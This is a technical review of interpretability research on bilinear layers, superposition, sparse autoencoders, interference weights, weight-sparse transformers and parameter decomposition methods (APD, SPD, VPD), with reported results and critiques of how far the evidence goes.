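A readable architecture has little practical use if it performs badly. The main alternative to a bilinear layer is SwiGLU, the gated MLP in many current language models, which passes the output of one of its two linear maps through a smooth nonlinear function before multiplying. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU in six-layer TinyStories models. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reports a similar comparison that also includes images. The table gives the final losses, where lower is better.

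| Experiment | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories, equal data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, TinyStories, equal time | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, TinyStories | 1.9065 | 1.9042 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, MNIST | 0.1431 | 0.0728 |
| Abohwo and Mosen, Fashion-MNIST | 0.5672 | 0.3605 |

(The TinyStories losses of the two studies aren't comparable with each other, because the models and tokens differ.)

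On text, the difference is small. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. At equal training time there was no difference, because the bilinear layer skips a step and runs slightly faster. Pearce and colleagues note that better-optimised code for SwiGLU might restore the difference.

On images, the bilinear networks had a much higher loss than the SwiGLU networks. Both had 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, so the bilinear networks were presumably less well calibrated there. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear networks were also less accurate, at 84.6% against 86.8%.

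Abohwo and Mosen wanted to keep the readable eigenvectors and close this gap. They put a gate back into the layer, replacing each number z in one of the two linear maps with

(z − c·sgn(z)) / (1 + λ|z|),

where sgn(z) is the sign of z, c is 0.01 and λ is 0.5. The gate is close to z for inputs of moderate size below one and levels off for large ones. Networks with this gate had losses close to SwiGLU's on all three datasets, and the most important eigenvectors computed from their weights had a similarity of about 0.95 to those of bilinear networks. But the layer is no longer quadratic, so its eigenvectors describe it only approximately, and worst on the inputs with the largest values. Since exactness was the reason to prefer bilinear layers to Belrose and Rigg's approximations, this gives up quite a lot.

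### Converting an existing model

Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to bilinear MLPs. The model's SwiGLU gate multiplies each number z by sigmoid(βz), a value between 0 and 1, normally with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½ for every input, so the gate only halves z and the layer is bilinear. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The loss was then about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same training but kept its gate, and the gap was still closing. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to lowering the probability of each correct token by about 5%.

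In the workshop version of the experiment, the converted model had a validation loss of 2.450 after 105 million tokens, compared with 2.294 for the ordinary model. With more training, the converted model reached 2.354 after 500 million tokens and was still improving, whereas the ordinary model had levelled off at 105 million. Setting β to zero at once worked as well as lowering it gradually.

Converting TinyLlama took 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of the 3 trillion it was originally trained on, so conversion takes little compute compared with the original training. But the researchers warn that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits in ways they can't predict. They recommend using the converted model as well as studying it, because an explanation of the converted model may not be true of the original. Neither paper reports any eigenvectors from TinyLlama, so the experiment provides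 no evidence about whether a model of that size can be read from its weights.

### How far the method has scaled

The largest language models since trained from scratch with bilinear MLPs appear to be those in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, at about 500 million parameters. Riggs trained four versions, with either a bilinear or a SwiGLU MLP and either ordinary or bilinear attention, and compared how long each took to reach a loss of 3.0. The two kinds of MLP were "basically the same", and bilinear attention caused most of the small slowdown.

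The tensor versions did much worse in his smaller runs, about the size of GPT-2 small. He suspects this is because the training settings he borrowed were tuned too closely to an ordinary model of that size, and doubts it means the tensor versions improve with scale. All the experiments cost around $500, and he guessed that four or five people were working on such models full time. No company seems to have trained a large one.

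The evidence from Pearce and colleagues is narrower than their conclusion that weight-based interpretability "is viable, even for large language models". They explained one hand-picked circuit in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For the models with 162 and 335 million parameters, they report how well a few eigenvectors predict autoencoder features in one layer, which is encouraging but doesn't explain what the layer does. At 1.1 billion parameters, they tested only whether the conversion works. Bilinear layers do look practical for large models, but nobody has shown that large bilinear models can be understood from their weights.

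Pearce and colleagues also argue for scaling up because the weights could be used to prove error bounds, whether or not the eigenvectors are readable. If we keep the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude and drop the rest, the error in the output for an input x is at most |λₖ₊₁|·‖x‖², where λₖ₊₁ is the dropped eigenvalue of largest magnitude. This holds for every input, including those that no dataset contains, and no method based on activations alone gives such a guarantee. They don't compute any of these bounds for a language model, however. The error reaches the bound only when the whole input lies along a single dropped eigenvector, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

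Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept that their method excludes most leading architectures. They argue that bilinear models are useful test beds even if nobody deploys them, because researchers can check claims about them exactly. That seems right for research on methods, but it leaves open whether findings from bilinear models carry over to the models in use.

Some eigenvectors will also have more than one meaning, whatever the size of the model. On MNIST, one eigenvector for the digit 1 matched strokes with one slant in its positive region and strokes with another slant in its negative region. *Weight-based Decomposition* predicts that this would be worse with sparser data. If each digit appeared in only one quarter of the image, for example, one eigenvector would probably combine unrelated patterns from all four quarters. Language is similarly sparse, because any one passage uses only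 a few of the many things a model can represent. Pearce and colleagues expect the problem to be most serious where many eigenvalues are large, since the eigenvectors for one output must be at right angles to each other.

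## Why orthogonal directions miss features in superposition

Superposition was one suspected reason why LIB failed on language models. A network small enough to work through by hand shows the problem precisely. It also shows that allowing non-orthogonal directions doesn't solve the problem, because many other sets of directions then fit the same weights.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of features through a narrower layer and then recover it. The network computes

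h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where x lists the strengths of the features, h is the narrow layer and b is a vector of biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i.

In one experiment there are five features and only two dimensions. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. (Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is store two features and ignore the rest, much as PCA would.) If we give each direction a length of one, which is close to what training produces, the rows of W are

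- (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)
- (0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95)

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, Wᵀh is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, and a negative bias shrinks the two values of 0.31, so the output is roughly right. If the first and third features are both present at full strength, Wᵀh is (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5). The largest value is for the second feature, which is absent. This mistake adds little to the average loss because two or more features occur together on only about 2% of inputs.

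### What the three methods return

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The squared entries in each row of W add up to 2.5, and the dot product of the two rows is zero, so WWᵀ is 2.5 times the identity matrix. Both singular values are therefore √2.5, or about 1.58.

The two singular values are exactly equal, so any perpendicular pair of output directions is equally valid. If we choose the horizontal axis as one of them, the corresponding input direction is (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20), which mixes all five features. We could rotate the pair until one output direction lined up with a feature, but the other would then fall between features. Nothing in the matrix favors one feature over another when choosing that rotation.

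LIB does no better. The features are independent and equally common, so the activations vary equally in every direction and whitening only rescales them. LIB then uses the next layer's derivatives. Each of the five outputs contributes its own feature direction whenever its ReLU is on, and by symmetry all five are on equally often, so the matrix M is again a multiple of the identity and LIB returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions. If some features were more common than others, the directions would no longer be tied and both methods would return a definite pair, but that is still only two directions for five features.

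Orthogonal methods work better on some other arrangements. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the pentagon collapsed into two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature. Two perpendicular directions can cover all four remaining features if we read both ends of each, provided that the pairs differ enough in strength for the method to single out those directions. Networks also tended to place features opposite each other when they never occurred together, which fits Millidge and Black's guess about why fire and ice shared a singular direction in GPT-2.

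By contrast, features that always occurred together had nearly orthogonal directions in a network that stored 20 features, in two such sets of 10, in 10 dimensions. PCA could therefore be a reasonable method on data that contained only one of the sets, even though the network as a whole used superposition. If language models behave the same way, that is another reason to try LIB on a narrow kind of text.

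The limit is weaker for bilinear layers, because only eigenvectors for the same output direction have to be perpendicular. Suppose a bilinear layer reads h and has five outputs, one for each feature, equal to (Wᵢ·h)². Each output's interaction matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the feature's direction. Analysing the outputs separately therefore gives all five directions, spaced 72 degrees apart.

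The problem comes back when one output depends on two features. For the output (W₁·h)² + (W₂·h)², neither eigenvector is a feature. One lies halfway between the two features, with eigenvalue 1.31, and the other is perpendicular to the first, with eigenvalue 0.69.

The limit on SVD and LIB doesn't depend on which shape the features form. A bilinear network, for example, might not learn a pentagon, because squaring turns an overlap of −0.81 into 0.65, so the layer can't discard negative interference as a ReLU does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the arrangement changes with the training objective, and that a quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU network forms several small shapes. It also cites evidence that some quantities in language models vary along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions,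 so one direction per feature is a simplification. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the tidy shapes were partly peculiar to their toy network.

### Too many exact sums

The matrix W can also be written exactly as a sum of five rank-one terms, one per feature:

W = W₁e₁ᵀ + W₂e₂ᵀ + W₃e₃ᵀ + W₄e₄ᵀ + W₅e₅ᵀ,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each term reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. The SVD misses this description because its output directions have to be perpendicular.

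The five terms are easy to find here because the input coordinates are the features and the terms are the columns of W. In a language model, most weight matrices take the residual stream as input, and its coordinates have no individual meaning, so the columns of these matrices don't correspond to individual features.

Dropping the requirement of right angles leaves far too many candidates. For example, we can replace the first two terms with

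½(W₁ + W₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ + ½(W₁ − W₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ,

which multiplies out to the same thing. More generally, take any invertible matrix A with five rows and columns. Since W = (WA)(A⁻¹), pairing each column of WA with the matching row of A⁻¹ gives another exact sum of five rank-one terms. The SVD's two terms are an exact sum as well, and a shorter one.

We can tell these sums apart only by looking at the inputs. If the first feature occurs alone, only one of the five feature terms is active, because the other four multiply it by zero, but both of the mixed terms above are active. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the feature description averages 0.25 active terms per input, while the SVD averages more than 0.4. But if all five features were present on every input, the feature description would use five terms each time and the SVD only two.

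The matrix is the same in both cases, so a rule that prefers few active terms gives different answers for the same weights, depending on the data. Something beyond the matrix has to settle the choice, and which terms the network uses together on real inputs is an obvious candidate. (Parameter decomposition later searched for such terms by optimisation.)

### Learning a dictionary from activations

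At the time, most researchers responded to superposition by looking for extra directions in the activations instead of the weights. A reader of Millidge and Black's post suggested sparse coding, which can find more directions than the matrix's rank. In December 2022, about two weeks after the post, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* that a simple version of sparse coding worked on artificial data.

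Their autoencoder multiplies an activation y by a matrix, adds biases and applies a ReLU to get a list of coefficients c. It then rebuilds the activation as Dc, where the columns of D are the learned unit-length directions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients.

The pentagon shows why the penalty matters. A dictionary of the five feature directions can rebuild the activation W₂ with a single coefficient of 1. A dictionary of directions along the axes can too, but it needs coefficients of 0.31 and 0.95, which add up to 1.26. Both reconstructions are exact, so only the penalty favours the feature directions.

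For the test, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge generated activations from twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, making some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then compared each true direction with the closest one in the learned dictionary. With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered nearly all of them, even when the dictionary was up to eight times the necessary size. When the penalty was too small, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well but still get the features wrong.

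The results on a small six-layer language model were weak. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features, although they had agreed on the artificial data. The researchers very tentatively estimated that a model with a 256-dimensional stream had over 100,000 features. One of them later regretted publishing the figure and suspected that the autoencoders had not been trained for long enough. The approach became popular anyway, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) used it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

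A dictionary can have more entries than the layer has dimensions, and its entries don't have to be perpendicular, so it avoids the limit that SVD and LIB share. However, according to the same author's later review of the method, the directions it finds are separable in the activations but aren't necessarily the ones the network uses, and they are probably too fine-grained. The review also notes that a dictionary doesn't summarise how features interact, which the weights determine.

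*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard measures of autoencoder quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights, across model sizes and layers. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score can't by itself show that a dictionary has captured something the network learned.

### Interference weights

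If we had a perfect dictionary of features for each layer, we could multiply the weight matrices between two features to get a single number for how strongly one affects the other. Researchers call this number a virtual weight because it is a product of the model's weights rather than a weight the model stores.

In the pentagon network, the virtual weights from input features to output features are the 25 entries of WᵀW. The five diagonal entries are 1 and copy each feature to itself, which is the network's task. Of the other twenty, ten are 0.31 and ten are −0.81. The task involves no suppression, and the negative entries are a side effect of fitting five directions into two dimensions, but they make the first feature appear to strongly suppress the third and fourth. The weights are therefore misleading here even though the features are correct.

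In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a trained transformer. They define interference weights as interactions between interpretable parts of a model that pass through the low-dimensional residual stream and are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) had already described such weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt.

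The transformer has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. Turner and colleagues described its MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. They then calculated the virtual weights among tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. These virtual weights numbered about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the transformer.

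One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". On the direct path from the current token to the output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

This matters for the tables of token pairs in Elhage and colleagues' 2021 framework, whose entries also connect one token to another. The size of the "utions" weight misrepresents what the model does, and a faulty dictionary can't be the cause because no dictionary is involved.

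Turner and colleagues measured two things about each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it. For a weight w that feeds an output token directly, this is

½ · w² · (average of s²·p·(1 − p)),

where s is the activity at the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives the output token. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model keep p close to zero. This is what happens with "utions", whose weight is roughly a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The second measure, helpfulness, is the average amount by which the loss rises when the weight is removed. It is negative for harmful weights.

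A weight's size was an unreliable guide to whether it was helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promoted pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful, but a feature for word endings in European languages, especially French, had its largest weights on Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide. Nearly all of the most effective weights in each group were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

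Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. That still leaves about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, so even a better filter that keeps every helpful weight would probably leave too many for a person to read.

About 2.4% of the weights in the sample account for 90% of the total benefit. For the whole model, that would be roughly 8 million weights, nearly three times its number of parameters. The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample was only about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. These totals treat each weight separately, and removing many at once could have a different effect. The model was also still improving when training ended, so some of the harmful weights might have shrunk with more training.

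Turner and colleagues suspect that the main problem is their choice of features. Describing the same model in terms of, say, languages and parts of speech instead of individual tokens could take far fewer weights. They also expect interference between the pieces that parameter decomposition finds, because those pieces pass information through the residual stream too.

### Single weights in sparse transformers

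Another approach is to train the network so that its original weights are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to be exactly zero, and isolates small circuits in them that perform particular tasks. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether each remaining nonzero weight can be interpreted on its own, over all the text the model was trained on.

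They took a random sample of nonzero MLP weights and did the following for each:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the positions in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Show those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to say when the weight matters.
3. Test each function by restoring the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false.

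A function passes if restoring the weight at the positions where the function is true recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it at all other positions recovers at most 25%. The function must also be false at half or more of the positions, which rules out functions that are true almost everywhere.

The researchers tested a sparse model trained on Python code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. About 98 to 99% of the weights in the sparse models are zero. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passed only if its average score over ten further samples of text was reliably high.

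| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description, but this range doesn't match any column of the results. The abstract of the ICML version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which agrees with the test on one new sample. The strictest test gives lower figures but a wider gap between sparse and dense models. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, and the sparse model's rate is about six times the dense model's.

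Some of the descriptions are very clear. One weight in the Python model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". A neuron in the same model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The neuron's activation alone would not show these distinctions.

The absolute rates depend a good deal on the test. Changing the language model that writes the functions shifted them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The amount of context a function can use also matters. For one weight that helps keep the Python model from closing a quotation too early, the best function limited to the current token scored −0.98, while one that could also use up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

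A passing function also shows only when a weight matters, not what it does there. Most of the functions just check for particular tokens, so even the weights that pass are not fully explained. Turner and colleagues note that sparse training makes models more interpretable but less capable. They also note that a replication by Drori, who trained the story models, found small, readable circuits that could misrepresent what the model computes.

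Superposition could explain the near-zero rates for dense models, since it would make each weight take part in many unrelated computations. However, the functions can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so a weight with a clear but more abstract role would fail in any of the models. Very few weights in dense models have a large individual effect, which also makes the weights' roles harder to measure. Dense models could still contain larger readable pieces, such as rank-one terms that combine thousands of weights.

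## What parameter decomposition kept and what it changed

Many sums of rank-one terms fit the weights of the five-feature network exactly, so choosing one requires a further rule. Parameter decomposition searches by gradient descent for components that add up to the network's parameters, and its rule is to favour sets of components where the network needs only a few on any one input. Its three main versions are attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, 2026). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey worked on all three.

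### Components that span the whole network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced APD, which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for component vectors P₁, P₂ and so on that add up to it. Each component has an entry for every weight, so it can cover several matrices and layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. The researchers expect a single component to hold that fact, and deleting the component should change nothing on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

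Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- Faithfulness: the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- Minimality: the difference between the network's output and the output it gives with only the few most important components for that input.
- Simplicity: the sum of the singular values of the active components' matrices, each raised to a power p below 1.

The simplicity loss pushes components toward low rank. A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is √2 has the same sum of squared entries as one with two singular values of 1, but with p = ½ the loss is 1.19 for the first and 2 for the second. Without this loss, APD could return the whole network as a single component and still do well on the other two losses.

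To pick the most important components, APD estimates how much each one affects the output:

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σₒ (Σᵢ ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ · P_c,ᵢ)² ).

The inner sum multiplies the derivative of output o with respect to each weight by the component's value for that weight, and adds the products. The outer sum averages the squares of these totals over the d outputs. APD then keeps the components with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per batch of inputs.

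The researchers justify the losses by description length. Suppose there are C components, and we describe what the network does on an input by listing the active ones. Naming each active component takes log₂C bits, and recording how strongly each of its rank-one parts is active takes another α bits. Two rank-one parts that always act together take 2·log₂C + 2α bits as separate components but only log₂C + 2α as one. If they often act apart, merging them wastes α bits whenever only one is needed. At α = 0 everything merges back into the original network, and as α grows every component becomes rank one. The number of mechanisms APD finds therefore depends partly on α, which the researcher chooses.

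On the five-feature network, APD found one component for each feature, which the SVD can't do because the matrix has rank two. However, APD needed a special adjustment for this network, and the researchers call training on it very brittle. The components APD found were also about a tenth too short.

They then trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). APD found a component for each function that used the same neurons as the original network did. When the researchers deleted half of the components, the error usually rose only slightly if they kept those for the active inputs, but it rose a lot if they deleted those too. Some components also partly computed a second function, so deleting a seemingly unrelated component occasionally raised the error a lot. APD also worked when the 50 neurons were split across two layers, though more of its components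 then mixed two functions.

Every APD component takes as much memory as the network it comes from, so in the worst case total memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. The results also depended heavily on the number of components allowed to be active, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

### Rank-one subcomponents and random deletion

To make the method less computationally demanding, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced whole-network components with subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. Subcomponents that act together can later be grouped into a full component that spans several ranks or layers.

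SPD also replaces the gradient estimate of importance with deletion. For each subcomponent, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)·r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, SPD may keep it, shrink it or remove it. One loss penalises any change in the network's output, and another penalises high values of g. The auxiliary network can therefore do well on both only by giving low importance to subcomponents that the network can do without, in whole or in part.

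The table compares the two methods on networks that store 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10. A perfect result would be 1 in every column.

| Network | APD, cosine similarity | APD, relative length | SPD, cosine similarity | SPD, relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD needed less tuning than APD and solved a harder version of the task on which APD failed. In this version, an identity matrix between the two halves of the network passes the hidden vector on unchanged. A method prone to feature splitting could divide that matrix into ever more specialised pieces. SPD had 20 subcomponents available but used only two for the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which is the fewest that can add up to it. It used five for the matrix that stores the features.

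APD and SPD gave different results for the second MLP matrix of the network that computes 100 functions. Both methods divided the first matrix into one piece per function. APD divided the second matrix the same way, but SPD found 50 subcomponents there that nearly always act together and so form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen.

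The researchers may be right about the second matrix, but they didn't know beforehand which answer to expect. If the penalty on importance is too strong, SPD splits that matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function. They reject this setting because it reconstructs the output poorly. That is a sensible reason, but it means the "ground truth" for this matrix came largely from the method under test. The five-feature network is better evidence because the researchers could say in advance which pieces a correct method should return.

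### Deletion by an adversary

In November 2025 other researchers applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small and used it to find induction heads in a toy transformer. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that no application of SPD had checked whether a model's output is preserved under the worst possible deletions instead of random ones. Their method, VPD, includes such deletions in training.

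A made-up example shows why this is a much harder test. Suppose 100 subcomponents rated unimportant affect the score of one token. Fifty each raise it by 0.1, and fifty each lower it by 0.1. The effects cancel if we keep all 100 or remove all 100. If we shrink each one by an independent random amount, the score typically moves by only about 0.3. But if we remove only the fifty that lower the score, it rises by 5. The adversary finds combinations like this by gradient ascent, adjusting the masks step by step to change the output as much as possible. It can shrink each subcomponent only as far as the auxiliary network rates it unimportant.

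This requirement also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Such a decomposition would have a separate component for every training input that reproduces the network's output on that input, plus one more component to make them all sum to the network's weights. Each input would then need just one component, but the components would have no relation to how the network works. Under VPD, the components for all other inputs count as unimportant on any given input, so the adversary can switch them back on and ruin the output.

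VPD also adds a penalty on subcomponents that matter often. Some subcomponents had done two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along their input direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The fire and ice lists in GPT-2 had the same form. For each subcomponent, the new penalty is proportional to n·log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of positions at which it is fully important. For one subcomponent with two jobs, each needed at 100 positions, the value is 200·log₂(201), or about 1,530. For two subcomponents with one job each, the total is 2·100·log₂(101), or about 1,330, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty.

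VPD makes two further changes that affect how we should read the results. First, it adds a leftover matrix for each layer so that the components sum exactly to the original weights, and it always treats this matrix as unimportant. Second, its auxiliary network is a single transformer that receives the model's activations at every layer and position, including later positions in the text. This gives it far more information than SPD's small predictors, which each received only one number.

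### Decomposing a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were ever noticeably important. On average, 205 mattered at each position in the text, or about nine per matrix.

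The next table shows how well the model predicts text when the researchers mask the subcomponents in various ways and omit the leftover matrices. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
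| Unimportant ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, equivalent to lowering the probability of every correct token by about a fifth. The 205-subcomponent explanation therefore describes a noticeably worse model. For comparison, the researchers cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. When it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They warn that this percentage is hard to compare across models because it depends on how efficiently each one was trained.

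The adversarial results are much worse. The researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions after various numbers of adversarial steps.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model's text still made some sense. After 320 steps, its predictions were almost unrelated to the original ones, although the adversary had changed only parts that VPD classified as unimportant.

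When each method was trained on its usual objective, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for a given number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, though VPD's results depended less on whether training and testing matched. The researchers also gave a language model a set of passages on which a subcomponent mattered, plus one on which it didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. It scored similarly on VPD and ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

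The clearest difference was in feature splitting. The researchers ran VPD with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. It always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. (This seems inconsistent with the earlier figure of 9,972, which counts subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million. Those should all count as active here too, unless the researchers ignored small importance values.) Transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew, roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This suggests that VPD's subcomponents depend less on an arbitrary choice of size. It doesn't show that they are the right ones, because a method can produce the same wrong subcomponents at every size.

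### Attention patterns shared between heads

In the attention of the model's second layer, VPD found the kind of rule that Millidge and Black suspected but could not identify from lists of words. One query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they raise attention to the last few tokens, whatever those tokens are.

A subcomponent of a query or key matrix can cover all six heads in a layer, and this pair acts in several of them. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attends strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no such visible effect. Someone who studied the heads separately would have found one "previous token head", which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but might have missed that other heads share the mechanism.

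The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is important on about 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head.

In a third example, which depends more on meaning, one query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains". It is usually important after "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem", but not after "he" or "they", even though its activation is high in both cases. This is because it affects attention only if a matching key subcomponent is active at an earlier position, and the two that match it respond to words like "it", "there" and "here". The mechanism is crude, since the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

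VPD measures how strongly a direction responds separately from whether the model needs it. The same distinction applies to the "herself" direction in GPT-2 small.

### What came from the SVD

The SVD's influence is the easiest to document. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD as similar to an SVD of a weight matrix, except that it allows more pieces than the matrix's rank and chooses them by their effects later in the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* lists Millidge and Black's work among earlier attempts to decompose parameters. It says such work found interpretable structure, but that the SVD can't separate mechanisms in superposition and is limited to single layers.

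All three versions of parameter decomposition still write weights as an exact or nearly exact sum of simple terms. APD's simplicity loss penalises singular values. To avoid computing an SVD at every training step, APD stores each matrix as a sum of outer products and penalises the size of each product, which encourages the stored vectors to line up with the component's singular vectors. SPD and VPD go back to rank-one terms, so they no longer need a penalty on singular values.

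Parameter decomposition drops the requirement that the terms be at right angles, which also removes the limit on their number. In the toy networks, this allowed a matrix of rank two to be split into five pieces. It is less clear that the language model needed the extra terms. A layer's six matrices can have a combined rank of up to 4,608, while the number of subcomponents that mattered ranged from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first. In the second layer, VPD found only 15 such subcomponents for the query matrix and 48 for the key matrix, each of which could have a rank of up to 768. Some MLP matrices elsewhere may have more subcomponents than their rank, but for these attention matrices the main gain over the SVD must come from choosing different directions rather than more of them.

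SPD and VPD also gave up part of what APD had gained. Each of their subcomponents belongs to a single matrix, so the criticism that the SVD is limited to single layers applies to them too, unless the subcomponents are grouped. The researchers wrote a grouping algorithm for VPD but rarely used it, because they could interpret most subcomponents without it. The algorithm groups subcomponents only by whether they matter at the same position in the text, so it can miss the connection between a query and a key that work together from different positions.

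Editing works much as it did in 2022, when Millidge and Black subtracted a singular term from a head. Bushnaq and colleagues took a subcomponent involved in completing emoticons and added the unembedding vector for the letter "o" to its output direction, so that the model completed them with an "o". In their comparison, a conventional low-rank update trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this manual edit. One trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text, but not on the rest of the dataset. The manual edit needed no training examples once the decomposition existed, but the task was a favourable case, since the researchers had picked it because it seemed to involve few subcomponents.

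### What resembles the local interaction basis

Four of the five people who wrote the APD paper (Braun, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and Mendel) had also worked on LIB. The two methods closely resemble each other, although the APD paper cites neither LIB nor its theoretical companion.

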